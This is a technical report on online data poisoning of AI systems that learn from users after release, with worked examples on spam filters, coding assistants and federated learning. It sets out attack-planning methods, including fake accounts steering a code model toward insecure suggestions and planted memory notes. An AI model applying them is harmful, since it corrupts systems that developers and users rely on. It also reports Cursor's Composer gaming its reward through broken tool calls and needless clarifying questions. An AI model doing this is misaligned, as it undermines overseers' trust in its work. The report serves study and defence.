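# Data poisoning of AI systems that keep learning after release

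## How AI systems learn after release and how outsiders reach the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker supplies or alters some of the data a machine-learning system learns from so that the system learns what the attacker wants, such as letting one kind of junk mail through or suggesting insecure code. If a system learns only once, before release, the attacker has to reach the data before then. But many systems keep learning from their users. Spam filters retrain on the mail that users report, recommenders learn from clicks, coding assistants learn from the suggestions that programmers accept or reject, and chatbots store notes about earlier conversations. Anyone who can open an account can give such a system data, watch how it changes, and then give it more. This repeated form of the attack is called online data poisoning.

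### Parameters, loss and one update

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as a score for how likely the email is to be spam. Its parameters (also called weights) are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts. A label is the answer the developer wants for a given example: 1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail. The loss measures how far the model's output lies from the label, and training means changing the parameters so that the loss shrinks. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the other way therefore lowers the loss, which yields the rule behind most modern training:

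new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The step size is a small number that the developer chooses.

A toy spam filter might have one parameter, *w*, the score it gives to any email containing the word "prize". If the loss is half the squared difference between *w* and the label, the gradient is *w* minus the label. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. If a user reports a "prize" email as spam, the label is 1, the gradient is −0.5 and *w* rises to 0.55. If the user had marked the same email as legitimate, the label would have been 0 and *w* would have fallen to 0.45. The update is the same regardless of who supplied the label or why.

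Ten false "legitimate" labels in a row lower the weight from 0.5 to about 0.17. Honest spam reports raise it again, and each one adds more when the weight is lower, about 0.08 at 0.17 but only 0.01 at 0.9. With a steady mix of reports, the weight stays near the average label. If a tenth of the labels on these emails are false, it settles around 0.9 instead of 1. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep submitting false labels, control a large share of the relevant data, or act when few honest reports are coming in.

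The step size also determines whether learning ever ends. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a network with 64 parameters. The parameters settle permanently if the developer lets the step size fall to zero. Otherwise, the network keeps changing as long as data arrive, and later users can still alter its parameters.

Often there is no correct answer to use as a label, so developers use a reward, a number for how well an output turned out. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual arrangement for language models: the model writes answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model in gradient steps. In a product with many users, the reward can come directly from what they do.

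Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model this way. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the editor shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so the best policy is to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted.

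That threshold depends on users responding honestly. Suppose programmers accept a suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should learn not to show it. If fake accounts that always accept it produce one in sixteen responses, the measured acceptance rate reaches 25% and the model keeps showing the suggestion. This hypothetical example uses the simplified reward, whereas Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and other factors. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so almost no one could produce a sixteenth of all responses. Targeting one rare code pattern would take far fewer responses, although honest responses to similar code would counteract the fake ones.

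### Five stages, and what a stranger can touch at each

When a system keeps learning after release, its developer repeatedly collects data, labels or scores it, updates the model, tests the result and releases the new version.

Outsiders have the most opportunity to influence training data when companies collect it from users. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on data from users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. GitHub may collect prompts, code around the cursor, comments, file names, repository structure, suggestions that users accept or modify, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Copilot Business or Enterprise, so the accounts that a stranger can open most easily are among those that supply the data.

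At the labelling stage, outsiders often provide the labels themselves, for example by reporting spam or accepting a suggestion. Labels can also be implicit. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats a user's follow-up message as evidence about the previous answer. It compares the model's original answer with what the model would have done after seeing the follow-up, and trains on the difference. A false complaint would enter training the same way as a fair one.

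Outsiders normally cannot control how the model is updated. The developer sets the step size and the number of examples averaged before each change. Users control how many examples they send and when. Ten poisoned examples in a batch of 1,000 have little influence on the update, but their share is more than 1% if the model gets them badly wrong, because a larger error usually produces a larger gradient.

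Testing is less safe than it seems. In a 2026 talk hosted by AI Engineer, a speaker described how Cursor uses user feedback and live metrics to inform its evaluations as well as its training tasks, so users have some indirect influence on the evaluations. Training data can also overlap with a test by accident. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an old snapshot of its own codebase had ended up in the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's in-house benchmark.

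Live tests have a different weakness, which is noise. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports 10.06% fewer dismissed suggestions per user with a new suggestion model than with its predecessor, but even that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small shift caused by an attacker could easily go undetected.

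Once a new version is released, any attacker with access can query it to check whether earlier inputs had an effect. The new version also shapes the next round of data, since users can react only to its outputs.

### Four ways of learning in use

The loop can turn in seconds or in months, and in some systems it never reaches the parameters.

| Way of learning | What an outsider supplies | When it takes effect | How the developer can undo it |
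|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on each item or small batch | Examples, labels, reactions | Almost at once | Restore an earlier saved version |
| Periodic retraining | Examples, labels, reactions | At the next release | Restore the previous release |
| Federated learning | Parameter updates from a device | At the next round of averaging | Restore an earlier shared model |
| Stored memory | Text that the assistant saves | When the assistant next retrieves it | Delete the entry |

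Online learning, in the strict sense, updates a model after each item or small batch. A system at the ride-hailing company Lyft comes close. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft deployed it in 2021 to match drivers with riders, and that it keeps revising its estimates from the outcomes of real matches. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the full rollout they ran extensive experiments that switched between the old and new policies.

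Periodic retraining leaves a gap between collecting the data and releasing the model. Copilot's suggestion model is currently developed in stages, which VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) lists as data curation, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL), and offline and live tests. Cursor describes its method as online or real-time RL, but this report treats it as fast periodic retraining because Cursor gathers a large batch of data and ships a new version every few hours.

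In federated learning, each user's phone or laptop computes an update from data that stay on the device and sends only the update to a server, which averages the updates and changes the shared model. The server cannot inspect the underlying data. An attacker who controls a device does not need to invent convincing training examples, because the device can send any numbers. If the server takes a plain average of 1,000 updates without capping their size, a device that multiplies its update by 1,000 moves the model as far as the original update would have on its own.

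*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) separates methods that update memories or reusable skills around a fixed model from methods that change the model's parameters. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) says that personal assistants still typically use a fixed model, and proposes turning each day's sessions into parameter updates before the user returns. A note planted in stored memory is a risk, but a developer can find and delete it. After the model has been trained on a day's interactions, there is no single entry to delete.

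### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on longer jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code under a programmer's direction. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that version in two phases, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor also described a further training loop that runs on live use. Daily Dose of DS dates that description to March 2026.

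In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor updates its Composer model. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint (the saved version of the model in service). Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from these interactions and turns them into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the weights, applies the changes and runs the new checkpoint through evaluations including CursorBench. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

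Updates are this fast because the method works best on data from the same model that it is updating. Reactions to an older version are a poorer guide to how the current one should change. Even fresh data gives a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch. This dilutes any one user's influence, but the short cycle lets a persistent user see results the same day.

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two results are modest gains in user behaviour, and they suggest that reactions from ordinary use can alter a deployed model in the way its developer intends. A poisoner would need to use such reactions to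 push the model towards behaviour the developer does not want.

Jackson and colleagues report failures that came from the model's own training, and describe no attack by users. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced such calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Editing rates fell until monitoring exposed the problem and Cursor changed the reward. Both failures resulted from ordinary decisions about which data to keep and how to score them, and every stage of a training loop involves similar decisions that can be exploited.

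Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to keep gaming its reward, because people trying to get work done object when the model fails them. The argument is fair for reward gaming but less reassuring about poisoning, where attackers supply some of the objections.

Tab's loop is shorter than Composer's. In the post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues report that it takes one and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint and gather the reactions needed for the next update. Cursor's later announcements do not describe a faster loop. *Introducing Composer 2.5* concentrates on simulated environments and synthetic tasks, and *Introducing Grok 4.6* on model-generated data and a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks. Neither states whether Composer's five-hour loop still runs.

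### Why developers accept the exposure

A developer could avoid most of this by training a model on curated data and then freezing it, but a frozen model gets worse as circumstances change, until someone retrains it. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change after release: the system's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, the developer's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. Engineers call non-malicious change in the incoming data "drift", and training on new data from use is the most direct way to keep up with it.

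Developers can simulate use instead of learning from real users, and for code this works well up to a point. Cursor's engineers found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. A model that imitates users introduces errors that real users don't. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) states more generally that, without learning from use, a model can be only as good as the data and environments its developers prepared beforehand.

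The reported gains are large enough to matter commercially. Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft credited its matching system with more than $30 million in additional annual revenue.

As a middle course, a developer can learn only from people it has reason to trust. GitHub began this way, training on interaction data from Microsoft employees. Acceptance rates rose in several languages, and GitHub then turned to the public for a more diverse range of uses. The public's data covers work that employees do not do, but it also comes from contributors whom nobody has vetted. Behdin and colleagues, who make the strongest case for continual learning, restrict it to settings where the feedback signal "exists and can be trusted". They count click-through and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, but a poisoner aims to make such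 feedback unreliable.

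## Kinds of attack: aim, target, access and timing

People sometimes give unreliable feedback without intending an attack. They press the wrong button, report as spam newsletters they once signed up for, and reject good suggestions because they are in a hurry. A definition of online data poisoning has to exclude this noise, along with the many attacks that fool a model without changing it.

### A definition and a test

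Online data poisoning is data poisoning of a system in use, by an attacker who acts repeatedly and can react to what the system has learned so far. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, put a version of this in symbols. At step *t* the system has parameters θₜ. A data item zₜ arrives, and the system applies its update rule *f*:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ)

The attacker replaces zₜ with another item, aₜ, so the system computes f(θₜ, aₜ) instead. The attacker can then choose the next poisoned item based on the parameters that the last one produced. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider online poisoning potentially more severe than poisoning a fixed dataset. Their formula describes a system that updates on every item. When a system is retrained periodically, the attacker adapts more slowly, once per release.

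In most cases, an input counts as poisoning if it meets two conditions. First, it must change the system and not just one output. This is true if the system would have treated some later input differently had the original input been deleted before the system learned from it, with everything else the same. Second, the person who supplied the input must have meant to steer what the system learns. This excludes honest spam reports, which also have a lasting effect.

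A spammer who writes "pr1ze" so that a filter misses the word is only evading the filter if the email doesn't affect how it handles later mail. But if the filter treats unreported mail as legitimate and trains on it, the misspelled email becomes a training example. If the spammer intended that, the same message is both evasion and poisoning.

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a language model will read it, such as a web page, in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. If the assistant forgets everything when the session ends, having read the text has no effect on the next session, and the attack is not poisoning. The text does affect later messages in the same conversation, but an effect counts as poisoning only if it reaches a new session or another user. This distinction is less clear for an agent whose session runs for weeks. The text can also affect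 later sessions if the developer keeps the conversation as training data.

An injection that makes the assistant save a note counts as poisoning under this test, because deleting the note would change the next week's replies even though no parameter has changed. The test therefore covers memory poisoning as well as the poisoning of training data.

When a model games its own reward, as Composer did with its broken tool calls, the failure is one of training. A different record would have produced a different model, but no outsider supplied anything in order to steer it, so there is no attacker's input to delete.

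An organised protest is harder to classify. Suppose thousands of drivers agree to give one star to every badly paid trip that a ride-hailing app assigns them. Deleting their ratings would change how the app matches drivers with riders, and the drivers intend to have that effect. If they dislike those trips, the ratings are accurate and the developer is getting the information it asked for. If they also give one star to trips they liked, to put pressure on the company, those ratings are false and work the same way as a saboteur's. The test cannot separate these cases, because the difference is whether the drivers mean the ratings they give.

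The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faces a similar problem in its current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy describes public tools for poisoning image datasets. Their makers wanted to help artists protect their copyright, but malicious users could do harm with the same tools.

The test can also fail for more technical reasons. Deleting one poisoned example among thousands may not noticeably change any output, so the deletion has to cover everything the attacker sent. If two attackers each sent enough to do the job alone, deleting either one's data may change nothing, even though both poisoned the system. Training a large model twice on the same data can also give slightly different results, so a fair comparison would need many runs with and without the input, which is rarely affordable.

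When an attacker removes or withholds data, there is nothing to delete, so the right comparison is with a record that includes the missing items. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all the literature concerns inserted or substituted text and that poisoning by deletion remains understudied.

Web pages are also hard to classify. If an assistant looks up a page afresh for each question, deleting the page changes later answers even though the assistant has stored nothing. This counts as poisoning only if "the record" includes material that the system consults but does not keep.

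### Three axes: influence, violation and specificity

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on classifiers along three axes. One axis, influence, separates causative attacks, such as data poisoning, which change what the model learns through its training data, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion, which exploit mistakes the model already makes.

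The security violation can affect integrity, where harmful items get through (false negatives), or availability, where the system blocks legitimate ones (false positives). Specificity runs from targeted attacks on a particular item to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. Two values on each axis give eight combinations, four of which involve training data. Barreno and colleagues illustrate these with a spam filter that scores emails by their words and retrains on new mail.

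In a targeted integrity attack, a spammer might want to get one sales pitch past a filter: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless emails that reuse its words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at words individually cannot tell the two apart, so once it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it lets the pitch through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it is harder with a word like "Viagra", which already points strongly to spam.

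The same attack becomes indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants of the pitch and doesn't mind which one gets through. This goal is easier because the filter only has to misclassify one of them.

An availability attack instead makes the filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam padded with words from legitimate mail, and the filter comes to associate those words with spam. In the targeted form, the padding imitates a particular message that the attacker wants to block. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a business owner who wants to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email. In the indiscriminate form, the padding is everyday vocabulary, and the filter starts to block ordinary mail. The victim may then switch the filter off and see all the spam.

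These availability attacks do not require false labels. The padded emails are spam, and recipients correctly report them as spam, so checking whether user reports are honest would not help.

The scheme fits spam filters well because these filters make only two kinds of mistake. Huang and colleagues, a team that shares members with the earlier one, widened the availability category to cover errors of both kinds, as long as there are enough to make the system unusable. They also added a category for privacy violations, in which an attacker extracts confidential information from the model.

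Attacks on language models are even harder to fit into this scheme. Fendley and colleagues point out that the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" came from work on classifiers, where an attack changes one label to another. Someone attacking a language model might want a certain word in the output, or something less specific, such as an insulting tone. Attacks on recommenders are hard to classify for a different reason. Pushing one product up the list pushes others down, which looks like both an integrity attack and an availability attack.

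The terms vary in meaning even within research on classifiers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call an attack targeted if it drives the parameters towards a particular model the attacker has chosen. Below, a targeted attack still means one on chosen inputs, people or topics.

### Access and knowledge

Two attacks can match on all three axes and still differ greatly in difficulty. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker can access.

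Anyone who can send an email can insert an item into a spam filter's data. Altering other people's items before they reach the learner requires more access, such as control of a server that the data pass through. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has this access. The extra access matters because altering an item removes honest data, whereas inserting one only dilutes it. Suppose 100 honest users label a kind of email as spam, and an attacker wants to lower the average label from 1 to 0.5. The attacker can either alter 50 labels or insert 100 false ones. Lowering the average to 0.1 takes 90 altered labels or 900 inserted ones.

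Attackers who can submit examples don't always control the labels. A user who marks mail as legitimate supplies the label, but someone who uploads a file to a malware-scanning service usually does not, because antivirus software labels it. Researchers call an attack "clean-label" if the attacker controls the examples but not their labels.

An attacker using a product like Cursor's Tab can choose the surrounding code but cannot reward a suggestion that the model never makes. This limits feedback poisoning, though less so if the model already sometimes makes the unwanted suggestion.

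An attacker using a backdoor needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour in training and later to present the cue that triggers it. If the service learns from its users, the attacker may be able to do both with one ordinary account.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary just as widely. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings, any defences and the entire data stream in order. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and all the data so far, but not future data. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box in between. A stranger with a Cursor account is near the black-box end. They can read a simplified version of Tab's reward and query each release,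 but do not have the weights or other users' data.

Barreno and colleagues deliberately err on the side of overestimating the attacker, and Wang and Chaudhuri argue that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. Assuming a well-informed attacker is a sensible way to test a defence, because secrecy may not last, but it is a poor guide to how hard an attack would be for an outsider. Success rates for all-knowing attackers are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed.

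### Timing and what the attacker is trying to maximise

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three situations. An offline attacker can see and poison a whole training set at once. Online attackers act item by item. A "clairvoyant" one knows all the data still to come, while an ordinary one has to guess it from what has arrived so far. Only this last situation resembles an attack on a live service. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker is clairvoyant, although their paper's title includes the word "online".

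Knowing what data will arrive later helps an attacker because the order of the updates affects the result. Take the one-parameter spam filter described earlier, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1 for the word "prize". Suppose it receives ten honest labels of 1 and ten false labels of 0. If the false labels come first, the weight drops to 0.35 and then recovers to 0.77. If they come last, it ends at 0.35. A filter fitted once to all twenty labels would have a weight of 0.5 in either case.

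The better order for the attacker depends on when they send spam. Suppose the filter blocks "prize" emails whenever the weight is above 0.5. If the false labels come last, the filter lets these emails through at the end, which suits a spammer who is waiting for the final version. If the false labels come first, the filter blocks these emails at the end, but the weight is below 0.5 after six of the twenty updates instead of four, so a spammer who sends mail throughout would prefer this order to the other.

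Wang and Chaudhuri named two attack objectives, semi-online and fully online. In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises a measure of damage *f* for the final parameters only, f(w_T). In the fully online setting, the system makes predictions while it learns, so the attacker maximises the total damage during training, f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T). In their experiments on four datasets, learners were more vulnerable in the semi-online setting. One likely reason is that the fully online total includes early models that the poison has barely changed.

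Many real attackers would fall somewhere between these settings. A spammer planning a campaign for Friday cares about the filter running that day, and if the filter is retrained periodically, only the released versions matter. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) covers such cases by giving each future round of training its own weight in the attacker's objective. Putting all the weight on the last round gives the semi-online case, and equal weights give the fully online one. The paper also limits how many rounds an attacker may poison and the size of the change in each, much as a live service might limit what one account can submit.

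### Where NIST's taxonomy differs

NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers access in more detail than Barreno and colleagues' scheme, with separate entries for control of training data, labels, the model itself, and outside resources such as web pages. Its definition of an integrity violation also suits generative models better, because it covers any output that serves the attacker's objective and does not depend on false negatives.

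NIST defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage and assigns evasion and prompt injection to deployment. This division doesn't fit a spam filter that retrains on its users' mail, because the filter is in both stages at once. NIST acknowledges the problem in discussing real incidents, including those involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's Gmail spam filter, where it says attackers relied on the models' continuing to update after release. But its classification does not distinguish whether an attacker acts once or repeatedly, knows what data will come later, or aims to affect the final model or every version before it.

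NIST would also put some attacks under the opposite heading from Barreno and colleagues. Operators often retrain the detectors that guard industrial control systems to keep up with sensor drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that it later misses a real attack. Barreno and colleagues would call this an integrity attack because a missed attack is a false negative, but NIST discusses it under availability poisoning.

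Blocking the competitor's orders is a targeted availability attack in the older scheme, but NIST associates availability poisoning with general degradation and treats targeted poisoning as an integrity violation.

Keeping the two axes apart is more useful to a defender. NIST says that monitoring standard performance metrics will usually reveal availability poisoning. That claim is reasonable if the whole filter gets worse, but a filter that blocks only one company's orders could still have a high average score.

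Attacks on stored content fit NIST's categories least well. NIST classes the poisoning of a knowledge base, a collection of documents that a language model searches before it answers, as indirect prompt injection, which it treats as an attack on a deployed system. It mentions memory only as a feature that agents may have, so it has no separate category for a note planted in memory that shapes a user's sessions for months. The lasting effect of such a note makes it more like poisoning than like an injection that ends with the session.

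A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as producing text, and adds an index of attacks on them. Its organising concepts still include life-cycle stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Six attacks on the axes

The table combines Barreno and colleagues' axes with the four that a live system requires. The knowledge entries give roughly the least an attacker would need to know, except in the last row, which gives what the researchers assumed the attacker knew.

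| Attack | Influence | Violation and specificity | Access | Knowledge | Timing | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling "prize" to get one email past a filter | Exploratory | Integrity, targeted | Sends the email | Trial and error | No learning involved | One prediction |
| Harmless emails that reuse the words of a coming sales pitch | Causative | Integrity, targeted | Inserts items; needs a "legitimate" label | That the filter scores words and retrains | Online, future unknown | The version in service when the campaign starts |
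| Spam padded with everyday words | Causative | Availability, indiscriminate | Inserts items; recipients label them | The recipients' language | Online, future unknown | Every prediction (fully online) |
| Fake accounts that accept insecure suggestions for a rare code pattern | Causative | Integrity, targeted | Chooses the surrounding code and reacts to outputs | Answers from each release | Online, at the pace of retraining | Every released version |
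| A false note in one user's assistant | Causative, if memory counts as learning | Integrity, targeted | Inserts text that the assistant saves | What the assistant tends to save | Online, future unknown | Every later session |
| Wang and Chaudhuri's laboratory attack | Causative | Availability in the wider sense, indiscriminate | Alters a limited number of items | Everything | Online, future known | Final model or every model; they tested both |

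## How an attacker plans a sequence of poisoned inputs

An attacker who can act after every update has to plan ahead, because each poisoned input changes the model and so affects how much the next one can achieve. Large alterations to an input are easier to notice and may take money or effort. The attacker has to choose between a few large alterations and many small ones, and decide when to make them.

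### Pushing an average from 0 to 1

Take a system that tracks the average of its inputs. Its one parameter, θ, starts at 0, and after each input it moves a tenth of the way towards that input:

new θ = 0.9 × old θ + 0.1 × input

This is the gradient update from the spam-filter example, with the same step size of 0.1. Every honest input is 0, so θ stays at 0 without an attack. The attacker can replace every input and wants to push θ to at least 1.

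If the attacker sends the same value *a* each time, θ equals *a* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after *n* steps. Sending exactly 1 never quite brings θ to 1, so the attacker has to send a value above 1.

| Input sent each time | Steps to reach 1 | Total alteration | Total squared alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 1.25 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

The blunt attack requires less alteration in total, but the gentle one has a smaller sum of squared alterations. The squared measure suits a system that checks for outliers, where one large alteration is more suspicious than two half its size.

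After moving θ to 1, the attacker must keep sending 1s to hold it there. If the attacker stops, clean inputs bring θ below 0.5 within seven steps.

### The attack as a control problem

Zhang and colleagues treat such choices as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics that engineers use to steer aircraft and run refineries. Here the attacker steers the learner by replacing each honest item zₜ with an altered one, aₜ:

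θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

Each step has a running cost:

g = λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (cost of altering zₜ into aₜ)

The attacker chooses λ, and a large λ makes reaching the goal matter more than staying close to the honest data. The attacker tries to minimize the sum of all running costs. Later costs count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

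Only the "distance" term changes with the attacker's goal. To steer the learner to a target model, the attacker uses the distance between θ and the target's parameters. To push it away from a good model, the attacker uses the negative of the distance from that model, so the term decreases as the learner moves away. For a backdoor, the term is the learner's loss on chosen examples that pair the cue with the response the attacker wants.

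The averaging example shows why an attacker benefits from planning ahead. Suppose λ is 10 and both terms are squared, so the running cost is 10(θ − 1)² + a². A greedy attacker, who counts only the current alteration and the distance right after it, gets θ no higher than 0.5. One unit of alteration moves θ by only 0.1 at the next step, which hardly seems worthwhile, but the greedy attacker ignores that most of this shift remains at the step after. An attacker who weighs the long run, without discounting, holds θ at about 0.91.

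In a real attack, the best plan depends on honest items that have not arrived yet, so Zhang and colleagues' attacker uses past items to estimate what future ones will look like. The attacker plans a whole sequence of alterations but carries out only the first. When the next item arrives, the attacker looks at the model's new parameters and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. A bad guess about the future does limited harm to the attack because the attacker never commits to more than one step of the plan.

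Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to plan the attack. Their nonlinear programming (NLP) algorithm samples one possible future from past data and uses a standard solver to find the best alterations over a fixed number of steps. It needs the formula for the update rule *f*. The other method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need the formula. It trains one neural network to choose alterations and another to estimate how well they serve the attacker's goal over the long run. The attacker must still be able to see the learner's current parameters, because the first network takes them as input. Zhang and colleagues' claim that DDPG also applies to black-box attacks is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

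### The price of not knowing the data

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on what an attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution of honest data. Let ε be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and C_max the largest possible cost of one step. Compared with an attacker who knows the true probabilities, the extra cost is at most

γ × C_max × ε / (1 − γ)²

If the honest items come from a finite list, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items observed, so observing four times as many items roughly halves the bound.

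The bound gives the right direction but is very loose. At γ = 0.99 it equals 9,900 × C_max × ε, while the total cost of any attack cannot exceed 100 × C_max, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. For a stream drawn from 100 distinct items, Zhang and colleagues' version for finite lists would require about 1.4 million observations to bring ε below that threshold with 95% confidence.

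One experiment used a learner that sorts numbers into two clusters and tracks the centre of each. The centres started at −2 and +2. The honest numbers clustered around −1 and +1, so they drew the centres inward, while the attacker wanted to move them outward to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker, 1,265 and 1,267 for the two planning attackers (NLP and DDPG), and 1,256 for a clairvoyant attacker with perfect foresight. The planners therefore reduced the cost by 65%, compared with 7% for the greedy attacker, and came within one percentage point of the clairvoyant attacker's reduction. They altered the early inputs heavily, which made them look worse than the greedy attacker at first, but later needed only small alterations to hold the centres in place.

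The pattern held on ten tasks with real data, each 300 steps long. NLP matched the clairvoyant attacker on the seven tasks where NLP could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limits on computing time restricted it to 20 steps, and DDPG did better than NLP. These were small problems even for 2019. Zhang and colleagues compressed the largest inputs, images of handwritten digits, to 30 numbers each and still allowed up to 24 hours of computing for 300 steps.

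### Choosing which inputs to alter

An attacker who can alter only some of the inputs must choose which ones. Wang and Chaudhuri studied this choice for an attacker who knows a stream of 400 items in advance and may alter at most *K* of them. If *K* is 40, there are more than 10⁵⁰ possible selections, so the attacker cannot try them all.

Wang and Chaudhuri's method first calculates how a small change to one item would affect the attacker's objective. The change alters the next set of parameters, which alters the one after that, and the method multiplies these effects along the stream. The attacker wants to raise the error rate, but the error rate changes in jumps, so it can't be used to find which small change would help. They replaced it with the smooth objective of making the classifier fit a set of examples whose labels are all reversed.

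They then tried three ways to search the stream:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the item where a small change would help most and adjusts it, until it has altered *K* items.
- The Interval attack tries blocks of *K* consecutive items and keeps the most damaging block.
- Teach-and-Reinforce spends part of its budget at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly. With 40 alterations and half of them at the start, it would alter the first 20 items and then every 19th.

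The first two generally did the most damage to the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most when damage to every version of the model counted. On handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and spam data, the attacks also beat an attacker who only flipped labels and one who ignored the order of the stream. They did not clearly beat these two attackers on a synthetic dataset with two features.

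The best items to alter depended on the learner's step size. If it stayed constant or shrank slowly, an attacker targeting the final model altered items near the end. In the averaging example, an input loses a tenth of its remaining influence with every later step, so only 12% is left after 20 steps. If the step size shrank quickly, the attacker altered items near the start, because later ones barely moved the parameters. These learners were also the most vulnerable. A developer who lets the step size fall towards zero stops later users from changing the model, but gives the earliest users more power over it.

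### Preparing a model for sudden collapse

A steady decline in accuracy gives the developer time to step in. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that avoids this by first making the model fragile while keeping its accuracy close to normal, and then sharply reducing its accuracy in a single update.

Ordinary training works because different batches of data mostly pull the parameters the same way. To a first approximation, one update changes the loss on test data by

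−(step size) × (gradient on the test data · gradient on the new batch)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It is normally positive, so learning from the new batch also lowers the loss on the test data. In a preparation phase, the attacker moves the parameters to a point where the product is strongly negative for one batch, called the trigger batch. Learning from that batch then makes the model perform worse on the test data.

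Each altered batch in the preparation phase must lower the dot product while keeping its gradient similar to that of the clean batch it replaces, so that accuracy stays high. The trigger batch can consist entirely of clean data. Unlike a backdoor's cue, it takes effect during training.

In the best-known result, Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean photographs for 20,000 updates, reaching 83.38% accuracy. After 1,000 poisoned updates, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 preparatory updates, a single poisoned update reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

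These figures come from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the devices' gradients directly. When the attacker could alter only the images, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 points. Some of the larger losses came from runs in which Pang and colleagues also raised the learner's momentum (how strongly past updates carry over) from 0.9 to 1.1, which an attacker who only supplies images could not do. The preparation was also not always well hidden. In one of the more damaging runs, accuracy had already fallen to 77.98% before the trigger arrived.

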